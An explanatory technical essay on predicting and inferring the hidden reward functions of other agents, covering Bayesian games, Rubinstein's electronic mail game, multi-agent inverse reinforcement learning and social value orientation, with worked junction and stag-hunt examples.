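# Acting among agents whose reward functions are hidden and differ

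## Why agents with hidden and differing rewards are hard to predict

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a person, a company, a trading program or a self-driving car. When several agents share an environment, the result of one agent's action depends on what the others do, so each has a reason to predict the rest. This is fairly easy when they all want the same thing and know it, but much harder when they want different things and cannot see what the others want. Economists began to treat the problem mathematically in the 1960s. It now also concerns people who build artificial agents, because software drives, trades and negotiates among strangers.

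A *reward function* is the rule that gives an agent a number for each situation and each combination of actions, and the agent tries to make these numbers large over time. Economists call much the same thing a utility function or payoff function. An artificial agent usually acts for a *principal*, the person or organisation whose interests it should serve. A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing actions given what it has observed, and a *counterpart* is another agent in the same interaction whose reward function the agent does not know. A *game* consists of the agents, their possible actions and their reward functions. A *best response* is the policy that gives an agent the most reward, given the policies of the others. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every policy is a best response to the others, so no agent gains by changing only its own policy.

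Most of the games below are *general-sum games*, in which the agents' rewards may partly agree and partly conflict. They also take place in a *non-cooperative setting*, where each agent acts for its own reward and no outside authority enforces agreements. Agents in this setting can still help each other, as two neighbours do when they lend each other tools for years without a contract.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that games such as chess and two-player poker, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, are unusually tractable. An equilibrium policy guarantees its owner a certain minimum whatever the opponent does, and if there are several equilibria, any policy from one works against any policy from another. An agent can therefore do reasonably well without knowing how its opponent thinks. Equilibrium policies carry no such guarantees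 in general-sum games, which are far more common. Among games with two players and two actions each, there are 144 distinct ways to rank the outcomes, and in the vast majority the players have some interest in common.

A counterpart in such a game is hard to predict for three reasons. First, rewards differ, so an agent cannot predict its counterpart just by asking what it would do itself in the same position. Second, rewards are hidden, so the agent has to guess at them. Third, even agents who know each other's rewards may face several equilibria, with no way to tell from the rewards which one the others have in mind. Better information about rewards solves only the second problem.

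### Two drivers at a junction

Suppose two cars reach an unmarked junction at the same moment, and each can go or wait. Going while the other waits earns 3, and waiting earns 0. If both go, they collide and each loses 10.

The agent's counterpart is either a hurried driver, who always goes, perhaps because it loses even more from a delay than from a collision, or a patient driver, who always waits. Write q for the probability that the counterpart is hurried. If the agent goes, it earns 3 with probability 1 − q and loses 10 with probability q, for an average of 3 − 13q. The agent should therefore go when q is below 3/13, about 0.23, and wait when q is above it.

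At q = 0.2, going has an expected payoff of 0.4. If the agent learns the counterpart's type before choosing, then four times in five it meets a patient driver, goes, and earns 3; otherwise it waits and earns 0. Its expected payoff rises to 2.4, so the information is worth 2.0, five times the expected payoff without it. The value of knowing the type is 10q below the threshold and 3(1 − q) above it, so it peaks at the threshold, at about 2.3. An agent should therefore be willing to give up the most for better information about its counterpart when it is closest to indifferent between going and waiting.

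So far, the only difficulty is that the agent doesn't know what the other driver wants. The hurried and the patient driver want different things, but once the agent knows which one it faces, it can predict that driver perfectly.

In the next case, both drivers have the same ordinary rewards, both know it, and neither has a fixed habit. The table lists the agent's reward first, then the counterpart's.

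| | Counterpart goes | Counterpart waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes | −10, −10 | 3, 0 |
| Agent waits | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

"Me first" and "you first" are both equilibria, because each driver does best to wait if the other goes and to go if the other waits. Knowing everyone's rewards is therefore not enough to predict what they will do. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which it goes first, which raises the separate question of whose reward should take priority. In a third equilibrium, each driver chooses at random and goes with probability 3/13. They then crash about once in 19 meetings, both wait 59% of the time, and each gets an average reward of 0, which is no better than always waiting.

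People solve this problem with conventions, such as giving way to the right. Without a convention, two cars that run the same software may do worse than people, since identical policies in identical positions tend to produce identical actions. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports a similar weakness in language models, where larger models reason better about other minds but can fail catastrophically when coordination requires unpredictability.

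Hidden rewards can hurt agents even when their interests hardly clash. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of two researchers choosing between problems C and D. One of them, a specialist, prefers C whatever her colleague does. Her colleague gets 1 if they work on the same problem, whichever it is. If he works alone, he gets 0 on D and −0.1 on C. He should therefore choose C only if he thinks the probability that she will choose it is above roughly 0.52. If he doesn't know her preferences and thinks she is equally likely to choose either problem, he picks D. He then gets 0 and she gets 0.5. If he had known that she prefers C whatever he does, he would have chosen C too, and each would have got 1.

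In the Stag Hunt, the standard example of a risky joint project, both players do best if both hunt the stag, and both know it. But in the version that Dafoe and colleagues use, a player who hunts the stag alone loses 1.2, while hunting hare is safe and earns 0. Each player will hunt the stag only if it thinks the chance of the other joining is above about 0.55. Agreeing on which equilibrium is best is therefore not enough to keep the players out of the worse one. Accordingly, when Dafoe and colleagues argued in 2020 for a research field devoted to cooperation, they listed understanding others as one of four capabilities that cooperation needs, alongside communication, commitment and institutions.

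### Harsanyi's types

The standard way to reason about unknown rewards goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. Before the late 1960s, game theorists studied almost only games in which every player knows every other player's payoff function. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, called this restriction a major analytical deficiency and traced it to an infinite regress.

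His example is two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. Firm 1's best price depends on what it believes about firm 2's payoff function. It also depends on what firm 1 thinks firm 2 believes about firm 1's payoff function, because that belief will shape firm 2's price. Firm 1 must then consider what it thinks firm 2 thinks firm 1 believes, and so on without end. Each level is a probability distribution over the probability distributions of the level below, and nobody could calculate a price by working through them all.

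The first step in Harsanyi's solution is to reduce all ignorance about the game to ignorance about rewards. Players may be unsure what physical results their actions will have, how others value those results, or which actions others can take. All of this can be treated as uncertainty about reward functions. For instance, an action that a player does not have is equivalent to one with a reward so low that the player would never choose it.

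He then collects everything private about a player into one label, its *type*. The type covers the player's reward function and its beliefs about the other players. In the example of the two firms, each firm's type includes its costs, its financial resources and whatever it has found out about its rival.

The key step is to imagine that, before play begins, a lottery draws a type for every player from a joint probability distribution, the *prior*, which all players know. Each player sees only its own type, and its beliefs about the others are the prior conditioned on that type. This removes the regress, because the prior already determines what every type believes about rewards, about beliefs, and about beliefs about beliefs.

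What remains is an ordinary game with a chance move at the start, much like a card game in which everyone knows the rules and the deck but not the other hands. Its name is a *Bayesian game*. A policy in it is a plan that assigns an action to each type the player might have. To judge an action a, a player of type t averages over the types t′ the counterpart might have:

expected reward of a = sum over t′ of P(t′ given t) × reward(a, what t′ does, t, t′)

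Policies are in equilibrium when every type of every player picks the action with the highest average reward over the types of other players it might meet.

At the junction, suppose each driver is independently hurried with probability 0.2 and otherwise has the ordinary rewards in the table. In one equilibrium, the ordinary type of driver A goes and the ordinary type of driver B waits. A expects 0.4 from going, since B goes only when hurried, and an ordinary B waits because A always goes and they would crash. In another equilibrium, the roles are reversed. In a third, ordinary drivers on both sides go with probability 1/26, which together with the hurried drivers makes the overall chance of meeting a moving car exactly 3/13. Assigning probabilities to the possible rewards makes it possible to calculate with the uncertainty about them, but there are still several equilibria.

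The approach is still used for artificial agents. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* describes ECON, a framework that treats coordination among several language models as a game of incomplete information and searches for its Bayesian equilibria. The models use beliefs instead of direct messages, and ECON can outperform simpler schemes that rely on resource-intensive message-passing.

Harsanyi did not claim that the lottery was realistic. It implies that each player exists, however briefly, before learning its type. His colleague Reinhard Selten suggested instead treating every type as a separate player and using the lottery only to decide which of them take part, so two drivers with two types each become four players. Battigalli (2023), in his lecture slides *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, calls the lottery a metaphor that represents beliefs about beliefs without having to write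 them all down.

### Missing types and private priors

The analysis depends mostly on the assumptions that the list of types is complete and that all players share the same prior.

An agent with an incomplete list of types can choose badly without noticing its error. For example, an agent at the junction might know only hurried and patient drivers and put q at 0.2. But one driver in ten might be distracted, a type missing from the agent's list, and go without looking. If the rest split as the agent believes, the true chance of meeting a moving car is 0.28, and going is worth −0.64 rather than the 0.4 the agent expects. More experience will not necessarily correct the error, because a type that starts with probability zero keeps probability zero whatever the evidence, so the agent can only explain a distracted driver as a hurried one. That explanation may still predict well at this junction,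 where the two types act alike, but it will fail where they act differently, for example if the agent sounds its horn.

Something like this may explain why, as Dafoe and colleagues report, self-driving cars that performed well among other autonomous vehicles struggled with assertive human drivers, even those who only inched forward at an intersection.

Lengthening the list of types to fix this can create other problems. Kojevnikov and Song (2025), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, note that other theorists have constructed a game with finitely many actions that has no Bayesian equilibrium when the list contains every conceivable hierarchy of beliefs. They add that the predicted behaviour can depend on how the analyst writes down the types, even when two versions describe the same beliefs. The choice of types is therefore a substantive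 modelling decision for anyone building an agent, and it deserves testing like any other.

The common prior has drawn more criticism. Harsanyi distinguished consistent games, in which all players' beliefs can come from one distribution, from inconsistent games, in which they cannot. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* (1968), he proved that the shared distribution in a consistent game is essentially unique, and argued for assuming consistency by default unless there is a special reason to doubt it. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asked why economists accept the common prior so readily. They let each person have a personal utility function without demanding any justification, but in practice they refuse to let people have personal probabilities, even though the standard theory of rational choice derives both separately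 for each individual.

The objection is fair for artificial agents, since two agents trained on different data by different companies need not have started from the same beliefs. It is less clear how much harm this does. Kojevnikov and Song prove that equilibria exist without a common prior under a fairly mild condition. There must be a reference distribution under which the players' types are independent, and every player must assign zero probability to any event that has zero probability under that distribution. This condition always holds when the number of types is finite. A builder can therefore drop the common prior and still have an equilibrium to compute, but must obtain a separate set of beliefs for each player to compute it.

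Errors in the prior can matter a great deal or very little. At the junction, moving q from 0.22 to 0.24 reverses the agent's choice, but little is at stake, because going is worth 0.14 in one case and −0.12 in the other. The effect can be much larger when the counterparts are also reasoning about the agent. *Payoff continuity in incomplete information games* (Rothschild, 2005) repairs a proof by Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris about when two priors lead to similar play. The conditions are restrictive, so play can be highly sensitive to the modeller's choice of prior.

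Suppose an observer asks two agents what they believe, what they believe about each other's beliefs, and so on, up to any fixed number of levels. *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* (Lipman, 2003) shows that in finite models, the answers are always compatible with some common prior, as long as the agents agree on what is possible. Any further consequences of a common prior lie in the levels the observer hasn't asked about, and those levels can still affect behaviour.

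### The electronic mail game

They can. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, constructed the best-known example. Two players each choose A or B. Usually A is the right joint choice, but with some probability below one half the situation is different and B is right. If both choose the right action, each earns 1. If both choose the wrong one, they earn 0. If they choose differently, the player who chose B loses 2 and the other gets 0. (Rubinstein's argument works for any loss larger than the gain.)

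Only player 1 learns which situation holds. When B is right, her computer automatically sends a message to player 2's computer, which sends back a confirmation. Her computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance of getting lost, say 1 in 100, and the exchange stops when one does. Each player sees only how many messages his or her own computer has sent. On average, the computers send about a hundred messages before one is lost. By then both players know that B is right, that the other knows it, and a long chain of further facts of this kind.

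They still cannot coordinate on B, provided player 1 chooses A when A is right. If player 2 has received no message, most likely A is right and there was nothing to send, so he chooses A. When B is right and player 1's computer has sent one message but received no confirmation, either her message got lost, which has probability 0.01, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost, which has probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The loss of her own message is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, and in that case player 2 chooses A. Choosing B would bring her at most 0.4975 − 2 × 0.5025, or about −0.51, while A brings at least 0, so she chooses A. Player 2 faces the same calculation with the roles exchanged when his one confirmation has gone unanswered. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so both players choose A however many messages get through.

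The players lack *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Rubinstein argues that players can be in a quite different position when this chain is very long but finite than when it is endless.

How seriously a builder should take this result is debatable. *Faulty Communication*, a later study of variations on the game, finds that the result still holds when message timing is more realistic and there are more players. But Dafoe and colleagues cite evidence that people can reason about each other's minds at least seven levels deep, and suggest that in practice two or three levels of shared knowledge may be enough for humans. An agent that stops reasoning at level three will never reach Rubinstein's conclusion, and will do better in this game as a result.

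A more useful response is to change how the messages travel. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* replaces the chain of confirmations with a mediator who informs both players in the same way. A player who hears from the mediator can be fairly sure that the other has heard too. With the rewards above, and if the mediator's two messages fail independently, choosing B on receipt is worthwhile as long as each message fails less than one time in three. Fewer levels of knowledge lead to better coordination. Designers can seldom control how deeply a counterpart reasons, but they often have a say in the communication protocol. I would put the effort there, because a broadcast to both sides takes far fewer messages than a hundred confirmations and coordinates the players better.

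Researchers now test language models on similar differences in knowledge. In the test prompts of *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026), one model plays a tailor and another a surgeon, and they win only if they pick the same word from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches" without communicating. In one version, each knows who the other is, and both know this, so "stitches" is a natural choice because it belongs to both trades. In another version, the surgeon does not know whom it is playing with, while the tailor knows about the surgeon. The tailor would then do better to predict what a surgeon would pick knowing only its own trade, and "scalpel" seems more likely than "stitches". Only the players' beliefs differ between the two versions, since the rewards are the same.

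### What may be hidden

A type can include everything private about a counterpart, which is convenient for proofs but not much help to someone who has to write the types down. In practice, there are five things to ask about. Any of them can produce the same visible action, such as a driver waiting, which is a large part of why rewards are hard to infer from behaviour.

- Its goals. This is the difference between the hurried and the patient driver, and it is what most people have in mind when they speak of hidden rewards. The counterpart may not be able to supply the answer either: Dafoe and colleagues note that people may lack conscious access to their own preferences, and that where interests conflict they have reason to misstate them.
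- The weight it gives to others. An ordinary driver goes if it puts the chance of the agent going below 3/13. A driver who cares about the agent's reward as much as its own goes only below 3/26, about 0.12. A spiteful driver accepts more risk than an ordinary one. Among language models this weight may well depend on the maker, since *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports exactly that split across providers and generations.
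- Its outside options, meaning what it can get by walking away. Give the ordinary driver a side road worth 1, and it will cross only if it puts the chance of the agent going below 2/13, about 0.15. In negotiations, hidden outside options are one reason why talks fail although a deal would have suited both sides.
- Its beliefs, including its beliefs about the agent. A driver with ordinary rewards waits if it expects the agent to go half the time, and goes if it expects this one time in ten. An agent that knows the counterpart's rewards exactly and its beliefs not at all can still get the prediction wrong.
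- How reliably it optimises. Harsanyi assumed that every player maximises its expected reward, and real counterparts slip. Return to the case where q is 0.2 and going is worth 0.4, and let both sorts of driver do the opposite of what they intend one time in ten. The chance of meeting a moving car rises from 0.20 to 0.26, going is now worth −0.38, and the agent should wait.

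## Inferring reward functions from observed behaviour

An agent that cannot see its counterpart's rewards can try to infer them from the counterpart's behaviour, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns as much as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the problem in 2000. Their observer watches an expert, assumes that the expert acts optimally, and looks for reward functions under which no other policy would have earned more. Rewards carry over to new situations better than habits do. For example, an observer who knows how much a driver dislikes delays and collisions can work out what the driver will probably do at a roundabout, where a record of what the driver did at one junction would be of little use.

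Unfortunately, many reward functions explain the same behaviour, even with a single agent. If every outcome earns the same, all policies are equally good, so a constant reward explains anything. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number changes no choice either. *Shaping terms* are harder to spot. Pick any number h(s) for each situation s, and whenever the agent moves from s to s′, add this to its reward:

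γ × h(s′) − h(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step the agent has to wait for it. Over a whole journey the additions cancel, except for −h(starting situation), which is the same whatever the agent does. So a driver who cares only about getting home may take the same roads as one who also enjoys every kilometre towards home and dislikes every kilometre away from it.

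Many researchers now look for the *feasible reward set*, which contains all the reward functions that fit the behaviour. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, build such a set from several imperfect demonstrators. Their method needs a stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the optimum, and it discards every reward function under which a demonstrator would have exceeded its limit. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, and is certain to shrink it if the newcomer shows enough new behaviour and has a tight enough limit. For example, if the earlier data cover 50 combinations of situation and action, and the newcomer spends a tenth of its time on others, a limit below 0.002 is tight enough, on a scale where the rewards of all combinations add up to 1. If the limit is too tight, however, the method may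 discard the true reward function. The constant reward function, which gives every combination the same reward, is never discarded however much data there is, so the observer always needs a further rule for choosing within the set.

### Several agents and the stag hunt

When several agents interact, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, so "optimal" no longer has a clear meaning. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with equilibrium. They assume that the observed policies form a Nash equilibrium, and define the feasible reward set as all combinations of reward functions, one per agent, for which this is true. In symbols, a combination belongs to the set if

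V_i(s; π_i, π_others) ≥ V_i(s; π′_i, π_others)

for every agent i, every situation s and every alternative policy π′_i. V_i is the total discounted reward that agent i can expect from situation s onwards, and π_i and π_others are the observed policies.

Each of these comparisons changes one agent's policy and keeps the others' as observed. The comparisons therefore do not constrain what an agent would want if the others behaved differently, which an observer often needs to know.

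In the stag hunt, many different reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Suppose an observer sees both players hunt stag. This implies only that each player earns at least as much from stag as from hare when the other hunts stag. Each player's rewards when the other hunts hare can be anything. The table shows an original game and two replacements from Freihaut and Ramponi that fit the observation equally well. Player 1's reward is listed first.

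| | Original | Game X | Game Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 stag, player 2 hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Player 1 hare, player 2 stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Both hunt hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The original game has two equilibria in which neither player chooses at random. In one, both hunt stag, and in the other, both hunt hare. In Game X, hunting stag is better whatever the other player does, so both hunting hare is no longer an equilibrium. In Game Y, it is also an equilibrium for one player to hunt stag while the other hunts hare.

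If player 1 switches to hare in the original game, player 2 will switch too, because 1 is better than 0. In Game Y, player 2 will stay with stag, because −1 is better than −10. If player 1 has inferred Game Y, it will therefore believe that it can hunt hare, keep its reward of 2 and leave player 2 with −1. In fact, player 1 will earn 0, and then 1 once player 2 has switched. The inferred rewards fit all the data but still lead player 1 to exploit a partner it had been cooperating with, and both end up worse off.

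Freihaut and Ramponi regard this ambiguity as worse than the single-agent kind, because different equilibria of one game can give the players very different rewards, while a single agent's optimal policies all yield the same reward. They consider accepting only reward functions that explain every equilibrium of the original game. But an observer normally sees just one equilibrium, and computing even one is intractable in general-sum games with many steps.

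### How many observations it takes

Freihaut and Ramponi also work out how much data is enough to estimate the feasible set. Their observer can pick any situation and any *joint action*, meaning one action for each agent, and see what follows. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples grows no faster than

γ² × R² × S × (A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ) / ((1 − γ)⁴ × ε²)

where S is the number of situations, R is the largest possible reward and Aᵢ is the number of actions open to agent i. The tolerance ε applies to the *Nash gap*, which is the most that any agent could gain by abandoning the policy computed from the inferred rewards. A gap of zero means that the policies are in equilibrium under the true rewards.

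The main obstacle is that the bound grows in proportion to the number of joint actions. If each agent has 10 actions, two agents have 100 joint actions and six have a million. The bound also rises steeply with the discount factor, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by about 12,000. The bound gives a number of samples that is sufficient for one simple sampling scheme, so a better scheme might need fewer. However, a real observer can rarely choose the joint actions, and nobody would stage a few hundred collisions to infer drivers' reward functions.

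More data cannot remove the ambiguity in the stag hunt either. With unlimited samples, the observer would know the feasible set exactly, but that set would still contain both Games X and Y. *MA-UITD* (2026), which infers rewards from recorded social behaviour, still starts from the premise that rewards in general-sum games cannot be uniquely identified without additional assumptions.

### Learning from mistakes

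One such assumption is that agents make mistakes, and make fewer of them when more is at stake. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, each agent chooses better actions more often, but not always. The usual version gives action a a probability proportional to

exp(β × expected reward of a)

where the expectation is over what the others do. The parameter β measures how reliably the agent optimises. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches a best response. For any two actions a and b, it follows that

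ln(P(a) / P(b)) = β × (expected reward of a − expected reward of b)

An observer can now infer both the direction and the size of the agent's preferences from how often it takes each action. For example, an observer who sees the agent choose stag 78% of the time can calculate how much it prefers stag to hare, whereas one who has only ever seen it choose stag learns just that stag is at least as good as hare.

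Freihaut and Ramponi return to the stag hunt with exactly this figure. Player 1 hunts stag 78% of the time and player 2 does so 89% of the time. The observer knows that both have the same rewards and that β is 0.5 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. Let A be a player's reward when both hunt stag, B its reward for hunting hare while the other hunts stag, C its reward for hunting stag alone, and D its reward when both hunt hare. Then

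ln(0.78 / 0.22) = 0.5 × [0.89 × (A − B) − 0.11 × (D − C)]

ln(0.89 / 0.11) = 1 × [0.78 × (A − B) − 0.22 × (D − C)]

The solution is A − B ≈ 3 and D − C ≈ 1, as in the original game. In Game X, D − C is −1, and in Game Y it is −9, so the observer can rule out both games. If the players had been equally reliable and had hunted stag equally often, the two equations would have been identical, and the observer could not have worked out both A − B and D − C.

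Even here, the observer doesn't learn A, B, C and D themselves. Suppose each player gets an extra 5 whenever the *other* hunts hare. Neither player can influence its own bonus, so their behaviour stays the same. But hunting hare together now earns them 6 each, twice as much as hunting stag together. An and Du (2026) prove the general result in *DIML* for agents that choose in this way. If β is known, an observer can learn only the differences in reward between an agent's own actions, separately for each thing the others might do. These differences are enough to predict the agent's next choice, but not to judge which equilibrium would be better for it.

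The observer also has to know β. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, point out that behaviour depends only on the product of β and the rewards, so a careful agent playing for low stakes looks just like a careless one playing for high stakes. They therefore fix the overall size of the rewards in advance. In one test, with 20 actions per player, they set this size wrong by factors from 0.1 to 10. The estimate of the players' reliability was wrong by a corresponding factor, but the estimate of how much each part of the reward mattered relative to the others stayed accurate. These estimates are good enough to predict a counterpart whose reliability doesn't change, but not knowing the true size of the rewards becomes a serious problem when someone has to weigh one agent's reward against another's.

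The agents that matter most also make few mistakes, and the better a counterpart plays, the longer an observer may have to wait for an informative one. For two agents in a quantal response equilibrium, Freihaut and Ramponi's bound on the number of samples has a further factor of 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the probability of the rarest action. This factor is ten thousand if that probability is 10%, and a hundred million if it is 1%.

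Freihaut and Ramponi cite uniqueness as another advantage, claiming that a game has only one quantal response equilibrium. This is true of zero-sum games, but general-sum games can have several unless the players are noisy enough. With the original stag hunt rewards and β = 5 for both players, they nearly always hunt stag in one equilibrium, while in another each does so less than 1% of the time. The equations above hold in both, so the observer can still infer rewards from either, but it cannot use those rewards to predict which equilibrium the players will settle on next time.

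### Rewards built from known features

Quantal response still gives too few equations to determine the rewards in large games. In a zero-sum game with 10 actions per player, the reward table has 100 entries, but the two players' action frequencies give only 9 + 9 = 18 independent equations. In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) address this by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the observer has to find only one weight per feature. For a delivery company competing over routes, the features might be travel time, fuel and tolls.

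The method first estimates how often each player chooses each action, then finds the weights that come closest to satisfying all 18 equations. Liao and colleagues prove that the weights are unique exactly when there are as many independent equations as features, so the weights in this game can be unique only if there are at most 18 features. When the weights are not unique, the method returns a set of possible weights.

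The drawback is that someone has to choose the features. Leaving one out causes much the same problem as leaving a type out of a Bayesian game, because the method will attribute its effect to the features on the list. Liao and colleagues also assume that β is known. Their results, like those of Virk and colleagues, apply only to zero-sum games, so they don't cover the junction, where both drivers want to avoid a crash.

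*Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2025) covers a wide range of general-sum games but has weaker guarantees. It also restricts rewards to a family with a few adjustable parameters, since otherwise a game in which every outcome gives zero reward would explain any behaviour. One part of the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the observed behaviour an equilibrium, while an opposing part searches for the deviations that would benefit the players most. For a large class of games, this finds suitable parameters in a practical amount of time, though they need not be the true ones. On data from the Spanish electricity market, the fitted game predicted prices better than ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method, even though its rewards had not been shown to be correct.

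Another way to reduce the number of unknowns is to assume that the reward is *separable*, meaning that it is the sum of a part that depends on the agent's own action and a part that depends on the counterpart's. Freihaut and Ramponi show that in zero-sum games this assumption determines the rewards up to a constant, if the players' reliability is known. But it also implies that the advantage of going over waiting is the same whatever the other driver does, which is false at the junction, where the advantage is 3 if the other driver waits and −10 if it goes. *MA-UITD* avoids this problem by attaching rewards to the situation in which the agents end up, so a crash can have its own low reward. If the new situation records everyone's action, this loses no generality, but it leaves as many unknown rewards as before.

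### The weight an agent gives to others

The assumption with the fewest unknowns covers how much an agent cares about others. Psychologists call this its *social value orientation* and express it as an angle φ:

reward = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other's reward

An agent with an angle of 0° is an egoist and ignores the other agent's reward. At 45° it weights both rewards equally, and at 90° it cares only about the other's. At −45° it is competitive and tries to maximise its own reward minus the other's.

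With the ordinary rewards at the junction, a driver with an angle between −45° and 90° goes if it puts the chance of the agent going below

3 / (13 × (1 + tan φ))

At 0° and 45° this gives the earlier thresholds of 0.23 and 0.12. At −45° the driver is competitive and always goes, because a crash hurts both drivers equally, while waiting can only leave it worse off than the other driver. At 90° the driver is altruistic and always waits. The competitive driver therefore behaves exactly like the hurried driver, and the altruist like the patient one. Adding this parameter makes the model more realistic, but an observer at this junction can't tell whether a driver's behaviour comes from its concern for others or from its own goals.

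Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, made an influential early attempt to estimate the angle from real traffic. They learned the drivers' basic rewards, such as those for progress and comfort, from recorded driving. They then predicted how a driver would move at each of a range of angles, and chose the angle whose prediction was closest to the driver's actual path. They tested this on 92 highway merges in Los Angeles, measuring the squared error in predicted position relative to that of a model that treated each driver in isolation.

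| Model | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
| Each driver in isolation | 1.000 |
| Game between egoists | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed angle | 0.821 |
| Game with the angle estimated during the merge | 0.753 |

Modelling the merge as a game between egoistic drivers reduced the error by only about 5%. Most of the improvement came from the angle. Measured in distance rather than squared distance, the full reduction is about 13%.

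Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers already in the lane. This is harder to interpret because merging drivers, whose lane is about to end, may simply have more to lose by waiting. Unless the learned rewards fully capture this urgency, the estimates of competitiveness will include some of it.

### Watching the same agents in different company

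An observer can separate an agent's own goals from its concern for others by watching it deal with different partners. Suppose the driver who always goes now meets a heavy truck that loses nothing in a collision. The hurried driver still goes. The competitive driver waits if it thinks the truck is more than 30% likely to go, because a crash would now leave it worse off than its rival.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, turn this idea into a theorem and two methods. They give agent i in a group of n agents the reward

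own reward + λᵢ × average own reward of the others

With two agents, λ corresponds to tan φ. An agent with λ = 0 is an egoist, one with λ = 1 values the others' average reward as much as its own, and one with a negative λ wants to harm them.

If agents make quantal responses and each appears in two sufficiently different groups, an observer can provably determine every agent's rationality parameter λ exactly and every agent's own rewards up to a constant. For three agents who play in pairs, three groups are enough. This works because an error in λ has to be offset by an error in some agent's own rewards, and an offset that works with one partner fails with another who wants different things.

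The theorem makes the strong assumption that the agents know one another's own rewards and only the observer has to infer them. This suits colleagues who have worked together for years much better than strangers at a junction, who are still guessing each other's rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis also assume that an agent is equally altruistic towards everyone, which rules out friends and rivals.

Their preferred method first estimates the agents' policies in each group. It then searches for rewards under which each policy is close to the quantal response to the others, so it never has to compute a whole equilibrium. They tested it on simulated agents in two settings. The first was a set of randomly generated three-player games with 512 situations and five actions, played by four agents in four different groups of three. The second was a kitchen where three slightly antisocial chefs worked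 two at a time. After inferring the chefs' rewards, they replaced one chef with an artificial partner, tried a range of values for its λ, and checked whether the remaining chef fared as well as with a partner that knew the true rewards. All versions received the same total amount of data. An error of 1 corresponds to random guessing.

| Method | Error in λ, random games | Error in λ, kitchen | Error in the chef's result |
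|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred method, several groups | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.025 |
| Preferred method, one group | 0.352 | 0.076 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, an earlier method, one group | 0.855 | 0.080 | 0.450 |

In the kitchen, even the methods with one group estimated λ fairly well, but they estimated the chefs' own rewards poorly. The preferred method had an error of 0.225 on those rewards with one group and 0.016 with three. Because of such errors, MAMQL's artificial partner provided things the human-like chef did not want, so making the partner more altruistic did not help the chef and sometimes made things worse.

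Using different groups matters less for Villin and Dimitrakakis' other method, which assumes that agents are in a quantal response equilibrium. In the random games with three players, its error in λ was 0.059 with one group and 0.040 with four. The simulated agents behaved exactly as the method assumes, but people are unlikely to. In games with four players, the method also became less accurate as the amount of data grew. The evidence for using several groups is good, but errors for real drivers or chefs are likely to be larger than those in the table.

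Agents that are still learning offer another kind of variety, because they try actions they will later abandon. An and Du use this to infer an unknown payment rule, such as a platform's bonuses, from the actions of simulated agents learning to respond to it. In games with three or four agents, they recovered the differences in reward well if they knew how the agents learned. When they assumed the wrong learning parameters, they predicted the agents' behaviour under changed conditions very inaccurately in every game they tried.

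### A checklist for inferred rewards

Whether an inferred reward function is good enough depends on what it is for. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) suggest measuring this by finding the largest loss each option could cause under any reward function in the feasible set. If the smallest of these worst-case losses is still unacceptable, the data are not informative enough for that purpose.

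In the stag hunt, the same observation can pass this test for one question and fail it for another. Under every feasible reward function, player 2 has no reason to abandon stag while player 1 keeps hunting it. But if player 1 switches to hare, player 2's predicted response in the original game is the opposite of that in Game X.

The table lists what an observer can usually carry over to a new situation, provided that the behavioural model is roughly right.

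| Inferred quantity | Can the observer rely on it elsewhere? |
|---|---|
| How much better one of the counterpart's actions is than another | Yes, if the data include both actions and the others behave much as they did before |
| The same difference when the others do something new | Only as far as the features or other assumptions justify it |
| Relative weights of the features | Yes, if the list of features is complete and the data determine the weights uniquely |
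| Overall size of the rewards | No, unless the counterpart's reliability is known independently |
| Weight given to others' rewards | Only if the observer has seen the counterpart with different partners |
| Which equilibrium is better for the counterpart | No, not from its choices alone |

Several signs suggest that the inference has failed, and most of them are cheap to look for:

- A constant reward function explains the data about as well as the inferred one. With imperfect demonstrators, this can also mean that someone set the limits on their shortcomings too tight, so that only nearly constant rewards survive.
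- Repeating the inference from different starting points gives different rewards that fit equally well. The feasible set is then wide, and the choice within it is arbitrary.
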